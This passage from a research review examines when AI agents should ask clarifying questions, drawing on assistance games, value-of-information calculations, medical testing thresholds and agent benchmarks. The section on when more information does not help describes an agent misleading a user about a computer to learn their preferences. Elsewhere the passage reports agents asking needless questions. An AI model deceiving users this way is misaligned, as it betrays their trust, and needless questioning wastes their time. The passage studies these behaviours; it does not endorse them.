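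In another simulation, a simulated person showed a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others. One kind of demonstrator went straight to the best area to collect as much reward as possible. The other chose a route that would teach the robot about several areas. Across 500 randomly chosen goals, the robot performed better after the instructive route, even though it interpreted both routes as if the person were working alone.

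An agent can learn in the same way from the answer to a question. A user asked about the customer records may reply, "Keep them, the auditors need the invoices until March." The agent learns to keep the records, and also what to do in April and which other files to leave alone. The threshold formulas count only the value of the direct answer, so they can undervalue asking a user who is likely to explain.

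### Work that can start before the answer

An agent in an assistance game chooses a whole plan, so it can keep working while it waits for an answer, as Wang and colleagues' purchasing agents do. Unlike those agents, it can also act on a guess.

The agent has no reason to ask about details that would not affect its actions, such as which meeting the user meant in the example of the contract for Alex. A system that tries to learn everything about the user's goal before deciding what to do might well ask about them.

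Methods other than assistance games can also avoid such questions. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a method that keeps reward learning as a separate task but chooses questions by how much they help to find a good plan, rather than trying to learn every part of the reward equally well.

An assistant can also learn to behave as if it were asking questions without being given a rule for it. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), two neural networks trained together scored 1 point for each object of the right kind and lost 1 for each wrong one. Only one network, the principal, knew which kind was right. In a test of whether the other network, the assistant, would seek out information, it contributed 1.9 of the pair's average 4.7 points. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and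 colleagues, 2025) describes the networks as inventing ways to seek information and answer questions. But networks that learn together can settle on signals that people wouldn't understand.

### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant tries to help a person build a house without seeing the person's plan. Each correct block scores 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. B and H are therefore equal, and if we count only the immediate reward, the assistant should place a block when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

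A standard training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), failed at this task. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of several adjusted versions built only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. Its neural network has four outputs:

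1. how promising each of the assistant's possible actions is
2. how much reward to expect from the current position
3. which block the plan probably has at each location
4. what the person will probably do next

The search uses the last two outputs in place of the goal and the person's next action, neither of which the assistant can see. The simulated person used in training also mattered. To create it, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people, trained a model to imitate those people, and added some planning so that the model built about as fast as they did.

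They compared the result with an assistant trained to predict builders' actions and then to imitate a human helper. The table gives averages from simulations and ratings from 16 people who built houses with each assistant without knowing which was which.

| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant | Helpfulness rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | | |
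| Trained to imitate | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | | | 4.0 |

The 16 participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The gap between the two trained assistants may be partly because the imitator had only nine recorded sessions of human help to learn from.

AssistanceZero cannot ask questions in words. It watches the person, acts, and treats corrections as evidence. In one case it built the walls of a house too high. When the person removed one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the others. Acting first and accepting correction suits Minecraft, where anyone can remove a misplaced block in one action. The study provides good evidence that large assistance games are solvable, but because mistakes in Minecraft are so easy to undo, it provides little evidence about what an agent would do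 before an irreversible deletion.

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train an LLM this way. The actions would be messages, one LLM would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the conversation completed it. They expect this to encourage clarifying questions more than current training, which often rewards a single highly rated reply. But the sketch has no penalty for taking up the user's time, so a developer would have to add one, or discount later rewards, to discourage needless questions.

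### Users who are still learning

An agent with a wrong model of how a person behaves will misinterpret their actions. Laidlaw and colleagues found that assistants trained with simulated people who built almost perfectly were the least helpful to other simulated builders. The near-perfect builders finished at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. An agent can reduce this problem by learning from records of how people behave, as AssistanceZero did.

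Helping someone is harder when they do not yet know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) reports simulations of people who were still learning which options they preferred. Assistance helped most of them when the robot had a correct model of how they learned. A robot that assumed they already knew their preferences, and that they made only occasional slips, could leave them worse off than no help at all. An agent that asks about deletion should therefore give less weight to a hesitant first answer from someone who has never considered the question than to the same answer from a records manager.

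Users also need effort to judge a proposal. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) includes this effort in its model of the user, and its assistant considers both how easily the user can evaluate a proposal and what the response would reveal. In the threshold formulas, a proposal that is hard to evaluate raises c and probably makes the user's answer less accurate.

### Answers that adapt to the agent

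Unlike a laboratory result, a person's answer can depend on what they expect the agent to do with it, so the same reply can mean different things when given to different agents. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a small building game.

Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds a block, and then the robot adds one. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. Suppose the robot starts with a 0.2 probability that the person wants the wide shape.

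A literal robot assumes that people build as they would alone. Someone who wants the wide shape must start at the side, while someone who wants the tall one starts in either place half the time. A block at the side is then like a positive result from a test for the wide shape, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.5. It raises the probability that the person wants the wide shape from 0.2 to only 0.33. The robot therefore puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape, so a person who wants the wide shape has no way to get it.

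A pragmatic robot assumes that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wants the tall shape can avoid confusion by starting on top, and loses nothing by doing so. The robot therefore infers from a block at the side that the person wants the wide shape. As a test for the wide shape, that move's specificity rises to 1, although the blocks and the possible moves are the same.

Which robot does better depends on how people really behave. The table gives average scores out of 2, calculated from the rewards in the paper.

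| Robot | People build as if alone | People choose moves to inform the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic | 1.2 | 2.0 |

At these probabilities, the pragmatic robot is better only if more than half of people signal deliberately. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that others have doubted pragmatic robots for this reason. They reply that such a robot responds more to what people do, so a person can always get the shape they want. This helps people who know the convention, but someone who starts the tall shape at the side without knowing it will get the wrong shape. If the robot could ask which shape the person wanted, and people who build as if alone answered correctly, the answer would be worth 0.4 points.

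Their method finds the exact best strategies only when every goal has its own signal and sending the signal loses nothing. They tested it by calculation, not with people. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first learning methods proven to be efficient for repeated assistance games. The assistant in these games sees only what the person does.

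The sensitivity and specificity of a clarifying question therefore depend partly on the agent's own rule. Suppose users learn that an agent always checks twice before it deletes anything, and start to answer its first question carelessly. If specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the lower asking threshold for the records rises from 0.46 to 0.73. Users who think an agent deletes too readily may instead reply "keep everything", even if they would be glad to lose the duplicates. A developer who changes when an agent asks, or what it does with the answers, should therefore measure the accuracy of the answers again.

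### When more information does not help

Free information cannot make a single decision-maker worse off on average, but two parties with a common goal can sometimes do better if one of them sees less. Emmons and colleagues describe a person who must install one of ten versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. Only some versions are available, and only some of those are compatible with the person's other software. The agent knows which versions are compatible but cannot tell the person. It can only hide versions from the list, and its best strategy is to hide the incompatible ones.

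Hiding an item gives the person new information if they know the agent's strategy, because the shorter list shows which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that if we judge the agent's strategy as a whole, including what the person can infer from it, there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the agent does not reduce the person's information. Similarly, an agent can inform a user by offering three readings of a request instead of ten, as long as the user can trust it to leave out only readings it has good reason to reject.

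The proof assumes that people make the best use of what they see. In another of the paper's examples, a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary states which is better, and a full manual also gives the values. If people make mistakes according to the formula from the off-switch game, with β = 1, they score 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. They do worse with the manual because those who learn that the better setting is worth only 1 choose the wrong one 27% of the time. The difference is small and depends on that formula, but it shows how extra detail in a question could make the answer worse.

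An agent may even have a reason to mislead someone to learn what they want. Emmons and colleagues imagine a user choosing between two computers for a job, both built around ordinary processors. The agent will later have to choose for the user between an ordinary machine and one with graphics chips. It can falsely present one of the two computers as a graphics machine and learn from the user's choice which kind they prefer. If the user and agent can exchange messages freely, at least one optimal pair of strategies always avoids such deception, because the agent can ask. The proof ignores the burden of exchanging messages, and Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that asking before every decision would be cumbersome.

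## Does calculating a question's value beat simpler rules?

Several research groups have compared agents that calculate a question's value, using figures estimated by an LLM, with agents that follow simpler rules. The agents that calculated usually asked fewer questions. The effect on the quality of their work was smaller and less certain, and in some tests a well-chosen simple rule did about as well.

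### How an LLM makes the estimate

Dong et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. use much the same procedure. Suppose again that the user may want the customer records deleted, stripped of personal details or kept whole, with the same gains and losses.

1. An LLM lists plausible intents. There are three here, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use five.
2. It scores each intent from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the program divides each score by the total. Scores of 6, 3 and 1 become probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
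3. It proposes actions and scores the result of each one under every intent. Here, stripping the records has the best average.
4. It writes several questions, typically five, and simulates the user's answer to each question under each intent. One question might be whether the user wants everything deleted.
5. After each simulated answer, it weights the intents again and looks for the best action.
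6. The program averages the results over the possible answers, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of asking. For the question about deleting everything, this leaves 2.6 minutes, as before.
7. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one. After a real answer, it starts again.

Dong and colleagues have the LLM state the probabilities directly instead of scoring each intent. In both versions the arithmetic is exact, but nearly all its inputs are LLM guesses. A score for how well an intent fits the conversation is also not quite a probability, because a request can fit two readings equally well even if nine in ten users mean the same one.

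### Guessing games, flights and shopping

Dong and colleagues tested the calculation with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

- guessing which of 100 animals a player has in mind, where a correct guess scores 1
- choosing among 15 diagnoses, using real conversations between doctors and patients, where a correct diagnosis scores 10
- predicting which of three flights a user will prefer, after seeing five of that user's earlier choices
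- buying a product from a request that leaves out details such as size or colour

Each rival agent either never asked questions, asked a fixed number, decided for itself when to stop, or asked until its confidence passed a cutoff. Dong and colleagues tried several fixed numbers and cutoffs and compared their method with whichever did best. This favored the rivals, since a developer would not know the best setting in advance.

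Dong and colleagues report that the calculation matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions, counting small shortfalls as matches. In the 12 comparisons with full figures in the appendix, the calculation came first in seven, tied in two and fell slightly short in three.

Some of the gain came from choosing better questions rather than from deciding when to stop. Gemini diagnosed 55% of cases correctly after an average of 7.6 questions chosen by the calculation, but only 30% after ten questions under the fixed rule.

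The agent that calculated each question's value also adapted to the stakes. In one animal game, it stopped after eight questions with the right answer, while an agent with a 90% confidence cutoff asked seventeen and gave the same answer. In one diagnosis, the cutoff agent stopped after nine questions and was wrong, while the agent using the calculation asked thirteen and reached the right diagnosis.

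A developer could get much of this benefit by setting a separate rule for each task. Dong and colleagues score the two tasks together by adding up the results of ten animal games and one diagnosis, then subtracting c for every question. With GPT-4.1 and c = 0.05, the calculation scored 9.07, and the best single rule, ten questions every time, scored 8.30. By the paper's figures, a 90% cutoff for animals combined with ten questions for diagnoses would have scored 8.96. That combination also benefits from hindsight, but the calculation beat it by only 0.11.

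### Why the agent asked too much

Both of the clear defeats came when Dong and colleagues raised the cost of asking. The table gives combined scores for Gemini.

| Cost of asking c | Best rival | Rival's score | Score with the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% confidence cutoff | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 90% confidence cutoff | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 50% confidence cutoff | 2.28 | 1.38 |
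| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

The last defeat may be worse than it looks, because the appendix gives a score of 0.70, not 0, for never asking.

The animal game probably explains these losses. At c = 0.20 it is not worth playing, because even a perfect player needs an average of 6.7 yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 equally likely animals, which subtracts 1.34 from a reward of 1. At c = 0.10 a perfect player would still finish with a positive score, but Gemini named the right animal in only 28% of games after an average of 8.5 questions, and in 15% after an average of 4.2.

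An agent with accurate probabilities would have stopped at once. If it has to guess immediately after the answer, one yes-or-no question raises its chance of success from 1% to 2%, so the question is worth 0.01. In the only animal game that Dong and colleagues print, the model's estimated values for its first three questions were 0.26, 0.22 and 0.20. At c = 0.20, an agent with estimates like these would ask two questions before giving up, and lose about 0.4 per game.

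When the per-question penalty c is lower, the same error helps. A perfect player gains 0.66 per game at c = 0.05, but only by asking several questions in a row. An agent that looks one step ahead with accurate probabilities would value the first question at 0.01 and never ask it. The inflated estimates made up for looking only one step ahead, so the good scores at low c are weak evidence that the estimates were right. Raising c from 0.01 to 0.05 also barely reduced GPT-4.1's average number of questions per animal game, from 11.8 to 11.5.

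### Missing details in tool calls

To call a tool such as a flight-booking program, an agent has to fill in details like the date and the airport. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) calculates the value of asking about each missing detail. It bases the probabilities on the number of possible values instead of having an LLM guess them. A detail with n possible values gets a probability of 1/n, and a free-text detail gets almost 0. The method multiplies these probabilities to get the chance that a complete call is right.

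Suppose the agent doesn't know which of four folders the user means or whether to delete or archive it. There are eight possible calls, each with a probability of 1/8. An answer about the folder raises the chance of a correct call to 1/2, so that question is worth 3/8. An answer about deletion raises it only to 1/4, so that question is worth 1/8. The agent would therefore ask about the folder first, even if deleting something by mistake is much worse than archiving it, because the method treats every wrong call as equally bad. The method also ignores hints in the user's wording that make an option more likely without settling it.

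The penalty for asking is also unusual. Suri and colleagues penalise a question only if the agent has already asked about the same detail.

They tested the method on 716 simulated conversations about documents, cars, share trading, travel and files. They made some requests ambiguous by removing up to three details. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o. ReAct is a common way of prompting an agent to alternate between reasoning and acting.

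| Method | Correct calls, ambiguous requests | Questions | Correct calls, complete requests | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 42.9% | 2.7 | 61.2% | 2.2 |
| Information gain | 45.6% | 3.4 | 67.0% | 2.9 |
| Prompt to look for ambiguities first | 54.3% | 2.1 | 67.0% | 2.1 |
| ReAct with details of the tools' options | 55.7% | 2.6 | 68.1% | 2.1 |
| Value calculation | 59.7% | 1.4 | 71.7% | 1.1 |

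The 7 to 39% increase in correct calls given in the abstract is relative, and equals 4 to 17 percentage points. An agent that simply has the tools' options in its prompt achieves about three-quarters of the same improvement over plain ReAct.

The reduction in questions is better supported than the 4-point lead over the best rival. If the spreads that Suri and colleagues report are standard deviations across tasks, that lead is less than two standard errors, while the difference in questions is about six. The results for Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, follow the same pattern. The agent still asked about one question per task when the request was already complete. A penalty on the first question would have given it a reason not to ask.

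### When the user can correct the result

The method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose, called REVOIR, treats the conversation as an assistance game in which the user may correct the agent after it acts. It compares two values:

value of acting = expected result now + chance of a correction × (expected result after the correction − cost of the correction)

value of asking = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question and answer

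The agent asks a question when asking has a higher value than acting. To save computation, REVOIR sets the chance of a correction to 1 minus the probability of the most likely intent. If that intent has a probability of 80%, the estimated chance of a correction is 20%. If the user cannot make corrections, the value of acting is the expected immediate result.

The first test used ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a 1947 film with several remakes. One LLM played a user with a particular version in mind, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. For REVOIR, only messages over a word limit carried a penalty, which rose with length. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

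| Method | Score if the first answer is final | Questions | Score if the user can correct | Questions and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.495 | 0 | | |
| ReAct | 0.541 | 3.8 | 0.568 | 5.1 |
| Entropy cutoff | 0.522 | 3.9 | 0.541 | 11.9 |
| Information gain, medium word limits | 0.540 | 5.3 | 0.577 | 6.9 |
| REVOIR, tightest word limits | 0.537 | 1.9 | 0.564 | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, looser word limits | 0.550 | 5.2 | 0.569 | 3.6 |

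With the tightest limits, REVOIR scored about as well as ReAct and asked half as many questions. But when it asked about as many questions as ReAct, the two scores were almost the same (0.544 for REVOIR and 0.541 for ReAct). REVOIR also processed between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens (word fragments) per conversation, compared with about 2,600 for ReAct. The extra computation probably matters less than two minutes of a person's time, but it could be too much for a trivial request.

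REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct it. The total fell at six of the seven word limits tested and rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, at the tightest. REVOIR relied on corrections instead of asking about everything beforehand, as an agent should when mistakes are easy to fix. Every other method asked at least as many questions as before and also received corrections.

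Larger and newer models gave similar results, with some exceptions. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than every version of ReAct when the first answer was final. Choosing questions by information gain scored slightly higher than REVOIR, but the methods based on uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR did. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best when it asked no questions. It listed the actors from several versions of the film, and the scoring did not penalise answers for covering interpretations the user didn't intend.

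More reasoning did not help the models decide when to ask. When GPT-5.4-mini worked as a ReAct agent with its reasoning effort set above "low", it asked very few questions, and its answers did not consistently improve. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to consider whether another question would help.

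### Planning breakfast

The second test of REVOIR used a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. The agent had to prepare a meal for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk in an omelette or drinks served first. All the agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B. The ranges cover both new users and users whose preferences were available for training or as examples.

| Method | Preferences met | Questions |
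|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28 to 29% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36 to 37% | 2 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 43 to 44% | 10 |
| Always asks | 51 to 52% | 22 |
| REVOIR, whole sets of preferences, no examples | 33 to 36% | 2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 49 to 52% | 2 |
| REVOIR, whole sets of preferences, with examples | 48 to 50% | 2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 56 to 59% | 2 |
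| Knows the preferences from the start | 66% | 0 |

The best version of REVOIR met 56 to 59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned model, and asked about a fifth as many questions, even though it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking and the other agents could ask along the way. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the other agents' results from an earlier paper instead of running those agents again.

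All four versions of REVOIR calculate the value of questions, but their results range from 33 to 59%. The weakest version did no better than ReAct while asking about the same number of questions. It weighed a handful of guesses, each covering all of the user's preferences. Keeping a separate probability for each preference added roughly 15 points, and showing the agent other users' preferences added several more. Much of the advantage therefore came from a better description of what the user might want.

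REVOIR stopped after two questions because it estimated that further answers would change almost nothing. It was not stopping to spare the user, since the penalty for each question was set at 0.0005 and an expected improvement of 0.05 percentage points would have justified another one.

### Independent comparisons

*CLEAT* adapted the method of Dong and colleagues for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tuned its threshold for asking. The paper compared the adapted method with others in ten settings, including travel planning and customer service. The adapted method did better than ReAct in nine, but it beat both of the study's simpler cutoffs in only three. One cutoff was based on how ambiguous the request was, and the other on uncertainty about the user's intent.

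*CLEAT* itself learns a question's value from results. During training, the agent repeatedly finishes a task from the same point in a conversation, sometimes after asking a particular question and sometimes without it. The question's value is the difference in average score between the two, and a small additional model learns to predict it. This method had the highest average score in all ten settings. On travel planning, it succeeded in 63.7% of cases, compared with 49.2% for the adapted calculation.

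This result suggests that the principle is sound and that the LLM's guesses are the weak point. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guesses, though, because *CLEAT* also trains the agent to make better use of answers. Without the additional model, the trained agent still succeeded in 59.5% of travel cases. A more direct test compared ways of choosing which questions to try during training. Choosing them by predicted value beat choosing them by information gain in all six settings.

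A developer can also influence an agent's questions without calculating their value. In *LHAW* (2026), researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 who its user was. When the user was a supervisor waiting to answer questions, the agent passed 64.9% of the checkpoints in its tasks. When the user was an executive, whose time was more valuable, it passed 56%, but each question improved the results by about 40% more. A short note about the user made the agent more selective, but could not ensure the right balance between asking and acting. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* also uses a prompt, which separates the agent's confidence in its next action from its uncertainty about the request, and reports better results than existing approaches on several benchmarks.

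### Simulated users and harmless mistakes

None of these value calculations has been tested on people with requests of their own. The tests used simulated users, who know exactly what they want and, in most of the tests, answer every relevant question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried a simulated user who answered a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still had the highest score when the first answer was final, and its performance declined less than ReAct's as such replies became more common.

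Nine people also checked the simulation. They read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them if they had shared the simulated user's intent. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they accepted 10 of the 18 answers it had rejected, and more than half of those 10 conflicted with the intent they were supposed to have. When they preferred one of two answers, the LLM judge chose the same one in 41 of 57 cases.

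In a pilot for Zheng and colleagues' experiment on clarifying questions, only 6 of 21 participants noticed that a recommendation broke a stated requirement. Real users may therefore correct an agent less often than simulated users do. If so, REVOIR would ask too rarely.

The scoring also leaves out the harm a mistake can do, because in nearly all of these tests the lowest possible score is 0. Dong and colleagues vary the reward for a correct answer, but a wrong diagnosis scores no worse than a wrong guess at an animal. In the terms of the customer records example, B varies and H is 0, so an agent never has a reason to leave things as they are. The calculation should have its greatest advantage over a confidence cutoff when a mistake does far more harm than a correct action does good, and these experiments do not test that case.

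## Do doctors, people and AI agents ask when it pays?

The threshold formulas give the range of probabilities in which a test or a question is worthwhile. Several studies have measured when doctors order tests and when people and AI agents ask for clarification.

### Doctors' thresholds

Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, gave 200 American and Swiss clinicians online descriptions of patients who might have one of five common conditions. They randomly varied the probability of disease and asked each clinician whether to rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. They used the answers to estimate the probabilities at which clinicians in each country switched from ruling the disease out to testing, and from testing to ruling it in.

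The last column below shows the ratio of the stakes, B/H, that each pair of thresholds implies if the test is perfectly accurate. In that case, the lower threshold is c/B and the upper one is 1 − c/H, so B/H equals (1 − upper) / lower.

| Condition | Doctors | Start testing at | Treat without testing at | Implied ratio of benefit to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | American | 4.5% | 55% | 10 |
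| Influenza | Swiss | 32% | 68% | 1 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | American | 3.8% | 76% | 6 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | Swiss | 0.7% | 58% | 60 |

Both groups would test over a wider range of probabilities for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, than for influenza. This agrees with the formulas, in which the range widens as B and H grow relative to the cost of the test.

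The two countries' thresholds differed, and the difference was significant for starting to test for influenza and for treating acute coronary syndrome. This doesn't show that either group was wrong. For influenza, the Swiss doctors' thresholds suit someone who considers the benefit and harm of treatment equal, while the American doctors' thresholds suit someone who considers the benefit ten times the harm. Ebell and colleagues suggest that differences between the healthcare systems may explain the gap. To find an error, researchers would have to measure B, H and c separately and calculate the thresholds from them, as de Rooij and colleagues did for tuberculosis.

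The other scenarios were less informative. For pneumonia, American doctors would treat at a probability of 48% and Swiss doctors at 64%, but the difference could be due to chance. The scenarios on blood clots in the leg and urinary infections gave no clear result, perhaps because they were badly worded. The study also didn't test how well doctors estimate probabilities for real patients, because the researchers supplied the probabilities. If an American doctor with the influenza thresholds in the table estimated a patient's chance of influenza at 60% when it was 30%, the doctor would skip a worthwhile test and treat the patient.

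### Regret and intuition

Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, explain departures from calculated thresholds by combining two ways of thinking. Deliberate thinking follows expected utility. Intuition compares the regret of acting wrongly, R_H, with the regret of wrongly failing to act, R_B, and ignores how probable each mistake is. It also has its own sense of how bad the test is, R_c. If intuition has a weight of γ, and w stands for γ / (1 − γ), their equations can be written as

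lower threshold = [(1 − Sp) × H + c + w × ((R_H − R_B)/4 + R_c)] / [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

upper threshold = [Sp × H − c + w × ((R_H − R_B)/4 − R_c)] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

When γ = 0, these are the ordinary formulas. Suppose a records manager gives intuition a weight of 0.2 and feels regret in proportion to the real losses, so that R_H is 90, R_B is 10 and R_c is 2. The lower threshold rises from 0.46 to 0.86, and the upper one reaches 1. At p = 0.8, the manager would leave the records alone without asking, although asking would gain 4.7 minutes. At p = 0.99, the manager would still ask before deleting them.

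A doctor who mainly fears missing a disease has the opposite bias and tests and treats sooner. The testing threshold falls when R_H + 4R_c is less than R_B. (The paper prints this inequality reversed, but the equation is clear.) If intuition decides everything, the doctor never orders a test, because the value of testing in the model is then halfway between the values of treating and not treating, minus the harm of the test.

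Regret is a plausible reason why doctors with the same evidence act differently. But each doctor in the model has a personal γ and personal regrets, so the model can fit many different thresholds. Regret explains the differences only if researchers measure these values separately, and Tsalatsanis and colleagues propose a rating scale for regret. A simple national difference in regret would not explain the thresholds in the table, because American doctors had the lower pair for influenza and the higher pair for acute coronary syndrome.

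### People in conversation

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether uncertainty matters most to people when a wrong action would have bad consequences. In their first experiment, 125 people chose replies in scenes such as one where a customer asks a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender could list everything, name only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer wanted. The experiment varied whether there were four drinks or eight, and whether the customer was equally likely to want either kind or almost certainly wanted a particular one.

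With eight drinks, uncertainty about the customer's taste multiplied the odds of a clarifying question by about five. With four drinks, it made no clear difference, because people who were unsure tended to list all four.

The researchers' model explains this by expected regret, which is also the value of perfect information. Naming the right kind of drink is worth 1, naming the wrong kind is worth 0, and listing everything is worth 1 − δ, where δ is the tedium of a long answer. If ε is the chance that the customer wants the less likely kind, the expected regret of the best reply is whichever of ε and δ is smaller. The chance of asking then follows a curve fitted to the data:

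chance of asking = 1 / (1 + e^(−3.6 × (expected regret − 0.18)))

| Drinks | Customer's taste | ε | δ | Expected regret | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | Unknown | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Eight | Nearly certain | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Four | Unknown | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Four | Nearly certain | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |

These percentages use the average fitted values. The model predicted people's choices significantly better than versions that left out either the tedium of a long answer or the uncertainty. But the fitted curve is far from a sharp threshold. It gives a 34% chance of asking even when expected regret is zero and asking could not help.

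In the second experiment, 120 people received instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to act, ask or do something else. The rating for asking a clarifying question was about 20 points higher when the instruction had two possible meanings instead of one, and a third meaning did not raise it further. Making mistakes more serious, as with the sledgehammer and the door, raised it by only 4.5 points.

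The lack of any further rise is compatible with the threshold rule. If a person would break down the wrong door half the time, asking is already worthwhile, and adding a third door doesn't change that. The weak effect of the stakes is harder to reconcile with the rule. Opening the wrong cabinet takes about as long as asking, yet uncertainty raised the rating for a question by 18.6 points when mistakes were minor and 21.2 when they were serious, with widely overlapping margins of error. So the prediction that uncertainty and stakes reinforce each other has good support in the first experiment and little in the second. Participants also only imagined the scenes. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not vary the burden of asking, so we can't tell whether people would have asked less if it meant interrupting someone busy.

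### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software company, Claude Code asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted in 7.1%. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

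When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so 13% of the time to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 11% of the time to ask for approval. It stopped more often (35%) to offer a choice between approaches, which may also be a way of finding out what the user wants.

Anthropic interprets the model's asking more often on complex tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. The data can't settle this, because they don't show what would have happened without the question. A low rate of asking may well be right for most of this work. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% of actions appear irreversible. A question that takes two minutes to answer is hard to justify if a wrong guess wastes 45 seconds and the user can undo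 it.

### Why the right rate varies

The customer records example shows how much the ideal rate of asking depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent receives many such requests, with p equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

| Harm of a wrong deletion | Time a question takes | Asking window | Share of requests where the agent should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.25 to 0.75 | 50% |
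| 90 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.46 to 0.97 | 94% |
| 90 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.61 to 0.95 | 68% |
| 990 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.87 to 0.997 | 25% |

An agent that asks half the time could therefore be asking too much, too little or the right amount. Even an agent that asks at the correct rate can ask about the wrong requests. In the first row, an agent that asked only when p was above 0.75 would also ask half the time, but it would make the wrong choice on every request. *CLEAT* tested methods on vague and complete instructions and found that methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in how often they judged correctly whether to ask.

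Rates of asking are also hard to compare across studies. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts any request for approval as a clarification, even if nobody answers it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), one OpenAI model asked three times as often when it ran in OpenAI's Codex software as in another program, perhaps because Codex gives the model a dedicated tool for asking. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of trials on office tasks in *LHAW*, but in only 52% of the unscripted sessions that Gulati and colleagues ran with tasks from the same benchmark.

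### Tests with missing information

Benchmarks can avoid part of this problem by removing a detail that the agent needs, so that researchers know a question would help. *LHAW* has 285 such task variants. It first ran agents without the missing detail, and classed the gap as critical if they always failed and harmless if they always succeeded. It then gave the agents a simulated user to ask. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

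| Tasks | Model | Attempts with a question | Success without a user to ask | Success with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Software tools | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Software tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Software tools | Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% |
| Code repair | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Code repair | Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69% | 73% |
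| Code repair | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |

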